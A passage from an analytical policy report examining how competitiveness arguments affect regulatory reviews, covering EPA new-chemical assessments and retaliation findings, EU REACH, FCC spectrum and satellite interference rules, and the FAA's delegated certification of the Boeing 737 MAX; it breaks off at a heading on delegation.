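The inspector general has not established how often managers removed hazards from drafts, or whether any chemical is more dangerous than its file indicates. The 2023 audit did not examine the disputed reviews, because staff had completed them under earlier procedures. Until September 2021 the record systems did not track edits, so they could not show who had removed a hazard from a draft. Of 52 guidance documents the auditors examined, 36 were out of date and 48 lacked a final signature.

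The later investigations into retaliation reconstructed some individual disputes. In one, an assessor classed a new chemical as toxic to reproduction, based on a study of a metabolite (a substance the body makes from the chemical). Researchers had tested an analogue, but they had given it to animals in peanut (arachis) oil. The analogue and the oil were both esters, and the assessor argued that they might compete for the same enzymes, which would make the analogue look safer than it was.

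In January 2020 the office's deputy director called the draft "disappointing" and questioned the use of the metabolite. The company objected in February. On a call in July, the senior science adviser said the company was "raising valid points", and in August he told the company the EPA would remove the reproductive warning. The final assessment relied on the analogue tested in oil.

This looks a lot like capture, since the finding changed after calls with the company and the analogue study was available from the start. But the deputy director had objected before the company did, and the adviser testified that he disagreed with the assessor about the oil. The investigators did not decide who was right, but independent toxicologists could if they had both versions and the underlying studies.

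Managers sometimes lost these disputes. A second *Report of Investigation* (2024) by the EPA Office of Inspector General describes one from May and June 2020, in which a manager wanted an assessor to follow an earlier assessment of a similar chemical. The assessor replied that this would treat harm to the fetus as harm to the mother and would not protect against developmental effects. Participants at a meeting agreed with the assessor. One manager then complained that it was "very difficult to steer the ship", and the senior science adviser suggested letting the assessor write it up to "build the record" of their performance, so winning the scientific argument could apparently still count against a reviewer.

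### What it found on retaliation

In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General reported on five scientists and concluded that the agency had retaliated against three of them for expressing differing scientific opinions. The office also concluded that the agency had violated the Whistleblower Protection Act in one of the three cases.

The investigators first asked whether a scientist's disagreement had contributed to a decision about their job. If it had, the EPA needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. The agency did not provide that evidence for two decisions about the assessor in the arachis oil dispute, a lower mark in the 2020 evaluation and a transfer out of new chemicals. The supervisor's written comments had blamed delays on "differences of opinion". The agency also did not provide enough evidence to justify a lower evaluation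 and a withheld award for the assessor in the fetal harm dispute.

The investigators rejected other claims, including some about promotions. They also found that shouting and insults did not legally count as a personnel action. In another case, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2024) did not substantiate the allegations of retaliation.

The 2023 auditors found no evidence that the division's written performance standards explicitly included the 90-day deadline, but one supervisor later confirmed to investigators that timeliness had counted in an evaluation. An audit of written rules can easily miss pressure that supervisors apply through ratings and transfers.

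### How the agency and its managers replied

The supervisor denied punishing disagreement and said that the rating reflected overall performance, including meeting deadlines stressed in the agency's strategic plan. The supervisor added that EPA guidance on differing scientific opinions was not issued until October 2020, too late for that year's work. Another manager denied any retaliatory motive and said they lacked the technical knowledge to take sides. The senior science adviser said that one assessor's drafts lacked explanation and needed extensive revision. The inspector general amended parts of the report in response but kept its conclusions.

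The agency told The Intercept (2021) that it was committed to scientific integrity and was hiring a contractor to assess the workplace climate. It accepted all four recommendations from the 2023 audit, but according to Mondaq, the corrective actions were still pending in November 2025.

The managers' concern about delay was reasonable, because assessors can be too cautious and someone has to be able to end a scientific argument. But the deputy director and the science adviser were outside the assessors' chain of command, and nobody formally ordered the assessors to change anything. The two sides exchanged edits until they agreed. A signed decision to overrule the assessor would have been faster and would have left both opinions in the file.

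This episode fails the three-part test for competitiveness because witnesses traced the pressure to the deadline, the backlog and the political appointees who wanted the backlog cleared, rather than to foreign rivals. It still shows how a competitiveness argument could work, because a demand for speed would reach reviewers in the same way whatever the reason for it.

Several safeguards worked poorly. The law barred the EPA from considering costs in its risk finding, but that was little help when managers argued about which animal study to use. The scientific integrity policy prohibited retaliation but did not prevent it. The day after PEER's first complaint, the deputy scientific integrity official forwarded it, with the scientists' names included, to everyone it mentioned. She wrote in her email that the scientists were entitled to whistleblower protection. PEER had already sent the agency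 a copy with the names, but forwarding it more widely revealed the scientists' identities to their colleagues.

The inspector general's power to get documents and testimony worked better, though the findings on retaliation took more than three years. The most useful reform may be the record system adopted in September 2021, because a reviewer can prove much more if earlier drafts survive.

### The cost of delay

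Chemical companies have good reason to complain about the wait. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had damaged relations with customers, ten said it had cost them money, and four said it had harmed innovation. GAO did not check these accounts independently, and 19 companies can't represent the whole industry, but the EPA's own record on deadlines supports the complaint about delays. Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports that an American Chemistry Council official wrote that reviews could take a year or longer.

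Six manufacturers said that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. If a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, a slow review keeps the more dangerous product in use. Peltzman made a similar argument about drugs, and it would hold even without foreign competition.

One company also complained that it couldn't judge whether the analogues behind the EPA's assessment were appropriate, because the EPA would not identify them. More openness about analogues would make it easier for companies to challenge bad reasoning and for reviewers to defend their assessments when they are sound.

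PEER thinks the program is too lenient. It says the EPA completed 3,830 reviews between June 2016 and November 2022 without barring any of the chemicals from the market. The agency can restrict a chemical without banning it, so a better measure of leniency would be how strict its orders are and whether companies obey them.

The size of the backlog suggests that review speed depends mostly on staffing. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. In fiscal 2024 the EPA received 192 notices and 242 exemption requests. At that rate, the backlog equals about 16 months of submissions if it includes exemption requests and about three years if it doesn't. Even so, the agency's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the equivalent of 61 full-time staff from its work under the chemicals law.

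### Priority for data centre chemicals

On 18 September 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it would prioritise new chemicals for data centre projects and their components. It cited the administration's AI Action Plan as a framework for winning a "hypercompetitive global race". Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, blamed a backlog inherited from the Biden administration and said the EPA wanted to "get out of the way". According to testimony to the inspector general, however, the backlog predates the 2016 amendments.

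To qualify, a company attaches to its notice a letter identifying the chemical's use and the data centre where the chemical or component will go. The announcement changed which files staff read first, but not the evidence they need, the five possible findings or the ban on considering costs. Bloomberg Law's *Chemicals for AI, Data Centers to Get Speedier EPA Reviews* (2025) reports that the announcement did not explain how the agency would decide whether a chemical qualified, which left the agency some discretion.

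The National Association of Manufacturers welcomed the plan in *EPA Puts Spotlight on New Chemicals Used in Data Centers*, arguing that reviews had not kept up with innovation and that a priority track would strengthen competitiveness. But Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News, in *EPA Moves to Prioritize Review of New Chemicals for Data Centers*, that the agency had not promised a "thorough but expedited review". Jonathan Kalmuss-Katz, a lawyer at Earthjustice, warned that companies could invent a connection to data centres, because the underlying executive order also covers power lines, gas turbines and semiconductors. The EPA replied that nothing in its announcement suggested it intended to circumvent the law.

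The critics had in mind a precedent from the Biden administration, which gave priority to biofuel chemicals for environmental reasons. The EPA approved some that Chevron wanted to make from plastic waste, though Kalmuss-Katz said the agency's own assessment had found "astronomical risks" to workers and neighbours of the plant that would make them. Earthjustice challenged the approval in court, and the EPA said it would withdraw it. So the agency can make a poor decision on a priority track without any competitiveness argument, and a lawsuit can help reverse it if outsiders have access to the risk assessment.

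The data centre track has so far been used too little to do much harm or good. By 20 February 2026 few companies had applied and the EPA had accepted one chemical for priority review, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026). Applications are possibly low because a chemical maker may not know which data centre will eventually use its product. The low number casts doubt on Zeldin's claim that chemical reviews were holding up data centres.

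The case meets all three parts of the test. The EPA made the competitiveness argument in an official document, changed a procedure, and linked the two in that document. But as far as the public record shows, the change did not loosen the review. In the first half of 2026, the agency made only 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microbes. It found that every other substance or new use it finished reviewing "may present an unreasonable risk", which triggers an order. If the EPA had quietly lowered its standard, it would probably have cleared more chemicals without restrictions, though the count doesn't show whether the orders became milder.

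### Proposals to change the rules and the law

In a larger change, the EPA is reconsidering its rule for evaluating the risks of chemicals already on sale. When the agency announced this, Zeldin said it would "help advance American competitiveness". The EPA would review whether to assess all of a chemical's uses at once and how to account for protective equipment. If assessors assume that workers wear respirators, they will calculate a lower exposure, and some uses that now fail could pass. That assumption makes the assessment more accurate where workers do wear respirators, but it endangers workers who don't.

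The EPA proposed the amendments in September 2025 and predicted in its 2026 agenda that it would issue a final rule in July. The record includes the competitiveness argument, and the proposal would change the review criteria themselves, so it comes closer to loosening a review than the data centre track does. The evidence that the argument caused the proposed changes is weaker, because the agency also said it wanted to follow the statute more closely and meet its deadlines.

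In Congress, the argument has centred on fees. The EPA's authority to charge them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In January and February, Republicans on a House subcommittee and a Senate committee circulated drafts that would renew the fees and significantly change other parts of the law. Because the program needs the money, companies that want changes are in a strong position, as in the 1992 bargain over drug fees.

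Democrats received both drafts coolly, and neither had become a bill by the end of June. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections (Aidala, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026), which makes the drafts less likely to pass as written. The law's future was still open in mid-November, when Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) listed the prospects for legislation among the topics of a December conference session.

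### Registration in the European Union

The European Union puts more of the work on companies. REACH, its main chemicals law since 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and hazards. The company must supply more data as the tonnage rises, and from ten tonnes a year it must also assess the substance's safety.

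Registration does not amount to approval, however, because the agency checks that a file is complete without judging the quality of the data. A company can normally start after three weeks unless it hears otherwise, and specialists examine only some of the files in depth. European reviewers have more data than their American counterparts but don't have to make a finding on each substance before it goes on sale, so managers have less reason to pressure them. But a poor study may sit in the register for years before anyone reads it closely.

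Industry has a serious case against the cost of registration. A toxicity study costs about the same whether a company sells ten tonnes or a thousand, so the cost per tonne is highest for low-volume and specialised products. Importers of chemicals must register too, which protects European firms from cheaper unregistered rivals at home. But a European manufacturer generally has to register a substance even if it exports every tonne, while its competitors in those export markets may face no such rule. Foreign factories can also use unregistered chemicals to make many kinds of finished goods for sale in Europe. In Vogel's terms, REACH is partly a rule about where companies produce, and that part does create pressure to loosen it.

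In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, "omnibus VI", as part of its effort to make European industry more competitive. It covered cosmetics, fertilisers and the classification, packaging and labelling of chemicals, but did not change the data requirements for REACH registration. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026), companies will have to withdraw cosmetics containing substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm faster than the Commission had proposed, and labels must remain legible.

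The package meets the first part of the test, and it changed some rules as the argument called for. But most of those rules concern what companies print on a label or put in a product, rather than how specialists review a substance. Simpler labels needn't make anyone less safe if buyers can still find the warnings. The Parliament was a safeguard on cosmetics because it could amend the proposal in public, a power EPA assessors lacked when political appointees pressed them to hurry.

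The Commission had also planned a much broader revision of REACH, but it dropped the plan in 2026. The news came at a meeting of the Parliament's environment committee on 27 April, according to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). The existing rules stayed in place, but companies avoided some stricter ones, since the revision could have required them to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. The test is hard to apply here, partly because the decision left the current review standard unchanged. Competitiveness was a prominent theme of EU chemicals policy at the time, and the Council of the EU's *Chemicals* names it as a goal alongside health, but that doesn't prove why the Commission dropped the plan. Internal drafts or the minutes of its meetings with industry might show the reason.

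The Commission can still make smaller changes to REACH by amending its technical annexes, which it can do with a committee of national experts and without a full new law. One possible amendment would tighten the rules by making companies allow for the many other chemicals that people and wildlife encounter at the same time. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) explains that each exposure can be within its own limit while the total is too high. But the annexes also set out the data that companies must supply, so the Commission could use the same procedure to require less data, with far less public attention than the omnibus received.

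## Case records from radio spectrum and satellite licensing

When the FCC's engineers review a new radio service, they mostly judge whether it will interfere with other users' reception. Those users are usually companies or government agencies whose own engineers can submit calculations and measurements. Technical evidence is therefore easier to find than in the chemical cases, but nearly all of it comes from parties with a stake in the outcome.

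### How one radio service harms another

A receiver works as long as the signal it needs is strong enough compared with the background noise. Another transmitter can interfere by using the same frequency. It can also interfere from a neighbouring frequency, because every transmitter leaks some power outside its assigned band, which engineers call "out-of-band emissions". Regulators prevent harmful interference by separating services in distance, direction or frequency, and by capping each transmitter's power and leakage.

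These caps are in decibels. 0 dBW is one watt, and each drop of 10 divides the power by ten, so −20 dBW is a hundredth of a watt. A gap of *d* decibels is a ratio of 10 to the power *d*/10, so a gap of 13 decibels is a factor of about 20.

### Weather satellites and the 24 GHz auction

Water vapour gives off faint radio waves at around 24 GHz. Satellites measure them between 23.6 and 24.0 GHz, and forecasters use the results in weather models. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) explains that agencies can't move these instruments to a quieter frequency, because the physics of the atmosphere determines the signal's frequency. Interference can also be hard to notice, because a little extra radio power can look like a little extra moisture.

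In 2017 the FCC opened frequencies from 24.25 GHz upwards to fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. It capped leakage into neighbouring bands at −20 dBW in any 200 MHz, the standard limit it had long used. It auctioned the licences between March and May 2019. In April, President Trump called 5G a race that America must win.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, thought the limit was far too loose. Its acting head, Neil Jacobs, told a House subcommittee that May that forecasters could lose about 77 percent of the data from these instruments to 5G interference. He said this could reduce the skill of forecasts by up to 30 percent, to roughly their 1980 level. The FCC replied that no validated study showed such harm.

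In November 2019 the World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments update the treaty on radio use, adopted limits much stricter than the FCC's. The table converts these limits into milliwatts and adds the limit the World Meteorological Organization favoured.

| Limit on leakage into the weather band | dBW per 200 MHz | Milliwatts | Fraction of the FCC's 2017 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rule at the time of the auction | −20 | 10 | 1 |
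| Conference limit for mobile devices | −29 | 1.3 | 1/8 |
| Conference limit for base stations | −33 | 0.5 | 1/20 |
| Mobile devices first used after 1 September 2027 | −35 | 0.32 | 1/32 |
| Base stations first used after 1 September 2027 | −39 | 0.13 | 1/79 |
| World Meteorological Organization | −55 | 0.003 | 1/3,200 |

The conference's decision supports the weather agencies' case for a stricter limit, but it doesn't confirm the 77 percent figure. Governments bargain over these limits, and NOAA later called the result a compromise. The figure also came from a model of networks that companies had not yet built.

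The FCC's *Modifying Emissions Limits* (2024) contains the best evidence for the old limit. Nearly 40,000 fixed microwave links operate just below the weather band under the same −20 dBW limit, and the FCC had seen no sign that they harmed the satellites. But a fixed link sends a narrow beam from one mast to another, while mobile equipment transmits in many directions. The lack of complaints also proves little if users can't detect the interference. A National Academy of Sciences committee on radio frequencies told the FCC that it could not verify whether the links had caused harm, and a society of remote-sensing engineers had no information either way.

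The same committee tried to show that even the 2027 limits were too loose. It considered a patch of land 14 kilometres square, the area that one satellite instrument records as a single pixel. The instrument can measure the patch's temperature to within 0.05 degrees only if stray power from the whole patch does not exceed about 4 milliwatts. The committee calculated that a mobile device at the 2027 limit could leak 0.4 milliwatts, so ten devices would reach that total.

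The FCC objected that the committee had not explained the 0.4 figure. This makes little difference, because converting −35 dBW directly gives 0.32 milliwatts, which raises the number of devices from 10 to about 13. The FCC's stronger objection was that the committee had assumed large numbers of devices without tying them to any real network, and that equipment doesn't all leak at the legal maximum at once. To settle the question, the two sides needed an agreed estimate of how companies would build 5G networks.

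### Why the agencies could not agree

American agencies had failed for two years to produce that estimate. The FCC manages spectrum for companies and local governments, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages it for federal agencies. The FCC sends its draft rules to NTIA, which circulates them to agencies such as NOAA and NASA and passes on their comments. A separate committee prepares American positions for international conferences.

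GAO found that the memorandum between the FCC and NTIA and the guidance for conferences both relied on consensus, with no clear procedure for cases where the agencies couldn't reach it. Nobody had formally updated either document in nearly 20 years. The agencies also had no agreed procedure for designing interference studies.

NOAA prepared five studies of the 24 GHz band between spring 2017 and summer 2018. The agencies agreed on the fourth by including results from both the FCC's methods and NOAA's, with NOAA's marked as provisional. They could not agree on the fifth, so the United States submitted no final study to the last technical meeting. The FCC and wireless companies asked to see the intermediate steps in NOAA's calculations, but NOAA couldn't extract them from the commercial software it had used. NOAA and NASA then redid the work with NASA's own software. The FCC received the new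 study in March 2019, the month the auction began, and disputed its assumptions about the networks and the satellite sensors. Meetings continued until May but did not resolve the dispute.

The FCC's request for the intermediate steps was reasonable, since nobody can check a model from its final answer alone. The events that followed are harder to defend. Shortly before an important international meeting, the FCC asked the White House to support its position. The United States then argued for the FCC's existing limit, although the studies it had submitted earlier pointed to a much stricter one. FCC officials told GAO, correctly, that countries may base their positions on things other than technical studies. But some officials at the agencies involved did not know who had made the decision or how. As at the EPA, a signed decision with reasons would have prevented that confusion.

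The weather agencies also hurt their own case by raising concerns late. The FCC first asked for comments on the 24 GHz band and its leakage limits in 2014, but NASA did not raise the risk to weather satellites until November 2017, and NOAA did not until June 2018. NOAA had assumed that the international conference would settle the matter first and that American rules would follow. The FCC later cited the agencies' silence as a reason to keep its limit. NASA has since built a system to track FCC proposals and its own replies, and the FCC and NTIA signed a new memorandum in August 2022.

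An early approval can also turn out to be wrong. In 2016 NTIA concluded, and NASA agreed, that the FCC's limit would protect similar sensors near 37 GHz. NTIA has since told the FCC that this limit does not match the international recommendation, and that the expected density of new networks makes stronger protection essential.

### How the FCC tightened the limit

The FCC adopted the conference limits in November 2024, five years after the conference, and they took effect in January 2025. They apply to all mobile equipment in the band, including indoor base stations. Wireless companies had wanted an exemption for indoor equipment, arguing that walls would block the signal, but they supplied no studies of how much would escape through roofs. Fixed equipment is exempt, including home modems that stay in one place while operating.

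Equipment already in use on 1 September 2027 may continue to meet the looser of the two conference limits. T-Mobile asked to install older equipment after that date if the FCC had already certified it. The FCC refused because companies could stockpile equipment to get around the new limit. It also rejected calls for limits stricter than the conference's, saying that nobody had shown a technical need for them and that NTIA, NOAA and NASA accepted the conference limits.

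The FCC applied its existing leakage limit to a new kind of network beside unusually sensitive instruments, and did not loosen the limit for the 5G race. The race may help explain why the FCC acted before the international studies were complete, but the record that GAO assembled doesn't establish this. The record does show that companies bought licences under a limit that the FCC had already said it might revisit.

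The weather agencies' side also used a competitiveness argument. NTIA (2021), writing for NOAA and NASA, urged the FCC to adopt the conference limits and encourage companies to meet the 2027 limits early. NTIA argued that this would keep the United States the world leader in telecommunications and let manufacturers sell the same equipment everywhere. The reasoning resembles Vogel's account of California's car standards.

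### The old limits on low-orbit satellites

The FCC's 2026 satellite reforms concern interference within the same band. A geostationary satellite orbits high above the equator at the rate the Earth turns, so it appears to stand still and a television or internet dish can point at it permanently. Low-orbit satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, cross the sky in large numbers and use some of the same frequencies. When one passes close to the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite, its signal goes straight into the dish.

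Governments set limits on this interference in 2000, based on low-orbit systems proposed in the 1990s. The limits capped the total power that a constellation could deliver to a dish, taking into account the directions in which the dish was most sensitive. According to the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), operators complied mainly by using fewer satellites to serve the same place on the same frequency, turning off transmissions near the high-orbit arc, and reducing power. Starlink could at first use only one satellite at a time for a given place and frequency. Using eight could raise its capacity there by up to 700 percent.

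Some of the best evidence that these limits were out of date came from companies they protected. SES and Telesat, which both run high-orbit satellites, agreed that the limits were much stricter in one part of the band near 20 GHz than in another, for no good technical reason. The method for checking compliance was also unrealistic because it assumed that an operator would always transmit from the satellite in the worst position. When governments wrote rules for higher frequencies in 2019, they chose a different method, based on how much service the high-orbit customer would lose.

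An American study compared the limits with the protection that high-orbit operators give each other. International rules treat interference between two high-orbit satellites as negligible once they are 6 or 8 degrees apart, depending on the band. Matching the protection of the old limits would require at least 25 or 46 degrees. Viasat, a high-orbit operator, replied that interference from passing satellites is intermittent, while interference between fixed ones is steady. The comparison is therefore inexact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the old limits were overprotective.

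### The tests that SpaceX ran

SpaceX ran tests in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana to measure how Starlink transmissions beyond the old limits affected ordinary receivers for high-orbit satellites. One test used eight Starlink satellites at once, all kept at least 4 degrees from the line between the receiver and the high-orbit satellite. The receiver's signal quality fell by less than 0.1 decibels on average, which would slow the connection by less than about 0.7 percent. In Colombia, the same arrangement made the link unavailable for an extra 0.05 percent of the time.

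High-orbit operators pointed out that SpaceX had tested only one of the two main bands, for months rather than through a full year's rain, and with receivers at the centre of the high-orbit beam, where the signal is strongest. DIRECTV, the satellite television company, asked for independent tests. The FCC declined, saying that they would take time, burden its limited staff and not necessarily produce different results. It added that DIRECTV had not offered to cooperate with SpaceX's tests, and that SES and Eutelsat, which also run constellations of moving satellites, could have made their own measurements.

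The criticism of the incumbents was fair, but the evidence still wasn't independent. A short FCC test at the edge of a beam, in the band SpaceX had left out, would have addressed two of the main gaps. The FCC instead gave SpaceX a waiver in January 2026 to operate in the United States as it had in the tests, and gave Amazon a similar one in February. It adopted the general rule in April.

### What the new limits allow

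Low-orbit operators can still follow the old limits. Otherwise they must try to reach agreements with high-orbit operators, and where there is no agreement they must meet four requirements:

- **Average speed.** Many modern links slow down instead of failing when reception gets worse. A constellation may reduce the data such a link carries by no more than 3 percent, averaged over time.
- **Outages.** It may make a link unavailable for no more than an extra 0.1 percent of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year.
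- **Steady interference.** Some links, such as satellite television broadcasts, can't adjust their speed. For 80 percent of the time, interference to these must be at least 10.5 decibels below the background noise, which means about 9 percent of the noise power.
- **Avoidance angle.** Satellites may not transmit to a place on these frequencies when they appear within 3 degrees of a high-orbit satellite serving the United States. This keeps them out of the main beam of even a 30-centimetre dish.

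These limits are based on the loss to the customer, so an operator with better antennas can use more satellites without exceeding them. They also let companies negotiate how much interference to accept. Under the old rules, a low-orbit operator had to meet the power limits even if the high-orbit company it might disturb was willing to accept more interference.

### The high-orbit operators' objections

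Eutelsat objected that an average can hide large, brief losses. Its example was a customer who loses 13.62 percent of capacity for 1 percent of the day, or about 15 minutes. That adds less than 0.14 percentage points to the average, far below the 3 percent limit. The FCC answered that the example assumed an unusually sensitive dish and required both companies' customers to need full capacity at the same moment. But the averaging problem doesn't depend on the dish, because a link could lose 30 percent of its capacity for 10 percent of the time and still average a 3 percent loss.

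Operators also worried about customers who pay for very reliable service. According to SES, a 60-centimetre dish can work 99.7 percent of the time, with about 26 hours of outages a year, and a dish twice as wide can reach 99.98 percent, with less than two hours. An extra 8.8 hours would add a third to the small dish's outages but multiply the large dish's by six. The FCC replied that the large dish would never suffer the full 8.8 hours, because it picks up much less interference from the side and operators must design their systems to protect the most sensitive links. This argument is persuasive for large dishes, but less so for a customer who needs a reliable link on a small one. The FCC also noted that none of the companies had submitted a service contract to show what they had promised.

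DIRECTV and EchoStar submitted simulations in which low-orbit systems broke the new limits. In one, Amazon's system used 16 satellites at once with a 2-degree avoidance angle and added outages of 1.47 percent in Utah. The FCC rightly answered that a system that breaks the limits can't operate that way, regardless of any simulation submitted during the rulemaking.

It had a weaker answer on combined interference. The old rules limited the total interference from all low-orbit systems, but the new ones limit each system separately. If three constellations each reached the limit for steady interference to the same television dish, the total would be about 27 percent of the noise. An international recommendation that Amazon itself cited sets the limit for interference from other satellite systems at 25 percent. Three systems at the outage limit could together cause 26 hours of outages a year.

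The FCC expects the real total to be lower because constellations will also reduce interference with one another. It noted that governments had not worked out how to apply the old combined limit in more than 25 years, and that nobody had modelled the combined effect for the new rules. It also said that nobody had proposed a combined limit, although in March 2026, months after comments closed, SES had suggested basing revised power limits on one. The FCC may well be right that the problem is distant, since few large constellations exist. But a limit would be easier to meet if it were set before operators had launched thousands of satellites and signed up customers.

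### Who checks compliance

Under the old rules, an operator needed a favourable finding from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, before it began service. Now the operator sends the FCC its own calculation of the effect on a standard set of high-orbit links, and the public can comment on it. The operator can begin service before the FCC rules on the calculation, as long as the operator observes the 3-degree angle, keeps to the settings in its calculation and causes no harmful interference.

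The standard set matters because operators have to design only for the links on it. SpaceX supplied 328 of them, and Amazon added four of the most sensitive links from its own analysis. High-orbit operators complained that SpaceX had left out small dishes on aircraft and other moving vehicles. The FCC replied that the high-orbit operators had not offered a comprehensive set of their own, but it told its staff to reopen the list within 15 days and decide within 60 days after comments closed. Low-orbit operators may have to adjust if staff add new links.

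The FCC was right to replace the old power limits with a measure of lost service. It also dropped the combined limit, a check that governments had never managed to apply. But it now allows service to begin before anyone at the FCC has approved the calculation, which removes a check that worked, even if the software behind it was crude. A high-orbit operator that suffers outages must now notice them, work out which constellation is responsible and persuade the FCC to act. The FCC says enforcement was hard under the old rules too, and SES had described a long interference problem under them, which is a reason to check calculations before service begins.

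The FCC said the new rules would "promote American leadership at a time of increasing global competition" and cited a comment that quick action could deter China from building a rival broadband network in space. These statements meet the first part of the test for a competitiveness case, and the criteria plainly changed. The evidence that competitiveness arguments caused the change is weaker, because SpaceX had petitioned for it and most of the FCC's reasons concern faster and cheaper internet service for Americans, especially in rural areas.

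### Licensing by certification

In July 2026 the FCC changed its overall process for reviewing satellite applications. Applicants used to submit long technical narratives, each in its own format, which staff had to interpret. They now fill in standard forms, certify that their system meets specific rules, and describe it more briefly. For example, an applicant might certify that its low-orbit satellites measure at least 10 centimetres on every side, which makes them large enough to track. An applicant that can't certify this must explain how others will track its satellites. The FCC says that most, if not all, of the specific technical and operating requirements stay the same.

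If an application meets the rules, staff presume that granting it is in the public interest. They look more closely at any part of an application that falls into one of seven categories:

- The applicant can't certify that it meets a requirement.
- It asks the FCC to waive a rule.
- It has a foreign licence and wants to serve the American market.
- It has reportable foreign ownership above 10 percent.
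- It wants priority over later systems, which requires a $10 million bond after approval.
- It wants frequencies with special restrictions, such as those that another company holds exclusively.
- It wants frequencies that federal agencies also use.

Several companies complained that nearly every application would fall into at least one category. If they are right, staff will still examine most applications despite the "default to yes", but they'll concentrate on the parts that trigger a category and accept the rest on the applicant's word.

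Relying on certifications is a good use of time where a rule is clear and someone can easily verify the answer. It is riskier for satellites than for ground stations because, as the FCC points out, it can step in if it has overlooked something about a ground station, but mistakes with a satellite may be difficult to fix after launch. A sensible safeguard would be to check a random sample of certifications in full before launch.

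The July order also restricts what reviewers can ask. Each request for information must relate to a specific rule or legal requirement, and staff should raise every known problem in their first request. The FCC wants to prevent "fishing expeditions", and applicants had a fair complaint about open-ended questions. But the agency rejected proposals to limit reviewers to one follow-up or to set a time limit on questions. If an application is still undecided 60 days after public comments close, staff must tell the applicant exactly why, but they don't have to approve it.

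Presumed approval is risky when a rule is wrong or incomplete. The 24 GHz dispute illustrates the risk, although it concerned mobile networks. Until 2025, equipment that leaked at −20 dBW complied with the FCC's rule, so a reviewer who could ask only about compliance would have had no reason to raise the effect on weather forecasts. Presumed approval therefore works best if the agency revises its rules quickly when new evidence appears, but the FCC took five years to adopt the conference limits.

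The competitiveness argument is more prominent in this order than in the April one. The FCC bases its opening appeal to space superiority on a presidential order of December 2025, and says the United States must be the best place for the industry to "build, operate, and license". But the FCC had proposed the "default to yes" two months earlier, in October 2025, so the presidential order can't have prompted it. Competition may have been a motive from the start, but the goals the FCC listed in October were faster processing, predictability, flexibility and meeting its legal duties.

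### What other agencies can still stop

The FCC used to hold back a whole application while federal agencies studied the frequencies they would share with the applicant. It can now grant a licence on condition that the company completes this coordination later. In the meantime, the company can launch and use other frequencies, but not the shared ones. This saves time without weakening the agencies' position on interference. The FCC also refused Amazon's request to let ground stations begin operating early in shared federal bands.

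A company may also get a licence before it submits its plan for limiting orbital debris, because engineers may still be designing the spacecraft. This is reasonable as long as the FCC reviews the plan properly before launch. But by then the company will have a licence and perhaps investors counting on it, so reviewers may find it harder to demand an expensive change.

Agencies with instruments in a neighbouring band are in a weaker position than those that share the band. The federal coordination requirement covers frequencies allocated for federal use, so an agency worried about interference from a neighbouring band may have to rely on the public comment period. Under the FCC's new rules, that period is usually 15 days, with up to 15 more for replies. The FCC had planned to let only those who formally opposed an application file the final replies, but after NASA and Verizon objected, it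 let anyone who had commented in the first 15 days file them. NOAA took more than three years to comment on the 24 GHz band, so it would need a much faster internal process to meet these deadlines.

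## Aviation and nuclear power: when someone else does the review

The FCC now accepts a satellite company's own statement that its system meets many of the rules. American aviation law goes further by letting the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoint an aircraft maker's employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether a design complies. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators examined this kind of delegated review in detail. The nuclear case dates only from May 2025, when the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to decide faster and rely more on safety work by other departments.

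### How an aircraft maker approves its own design

The FAA must certify every American airliner design before an airline can fly it. The agency has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than visiting officials do, and the FAA doesn't have the staff to check every part.

The FAA changed how it delegates review in the 2000s, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The agency used to appoint individual engineers, who kept in regular contact with an FAA official. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a program it created in 2005, it authorises a whole company. An experienced company such as Boeing then chooses which of its employees will act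 for the FAA.

The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep anything new or critical to safety, but in practice it delegated nearly everything. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing these approvals, called "authorized representatives", while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 24 engineers, six of them senior. Each engineer had more than 60 representatives to oversee, in addition to their own certification work.

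Boeing pays and supervises its representatives, who deal with the FAA through Boeing managers. The FAA wanted this arrangement because its specialists were spending too much time on questions from Boeing. But an international panel that reviewed the MAX at the FAA's request found that the extra layers of management made it harder for representatives to raise concerns. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both this system and the earlier one told the *Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA once took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work it doubted.

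### The case for delegating more

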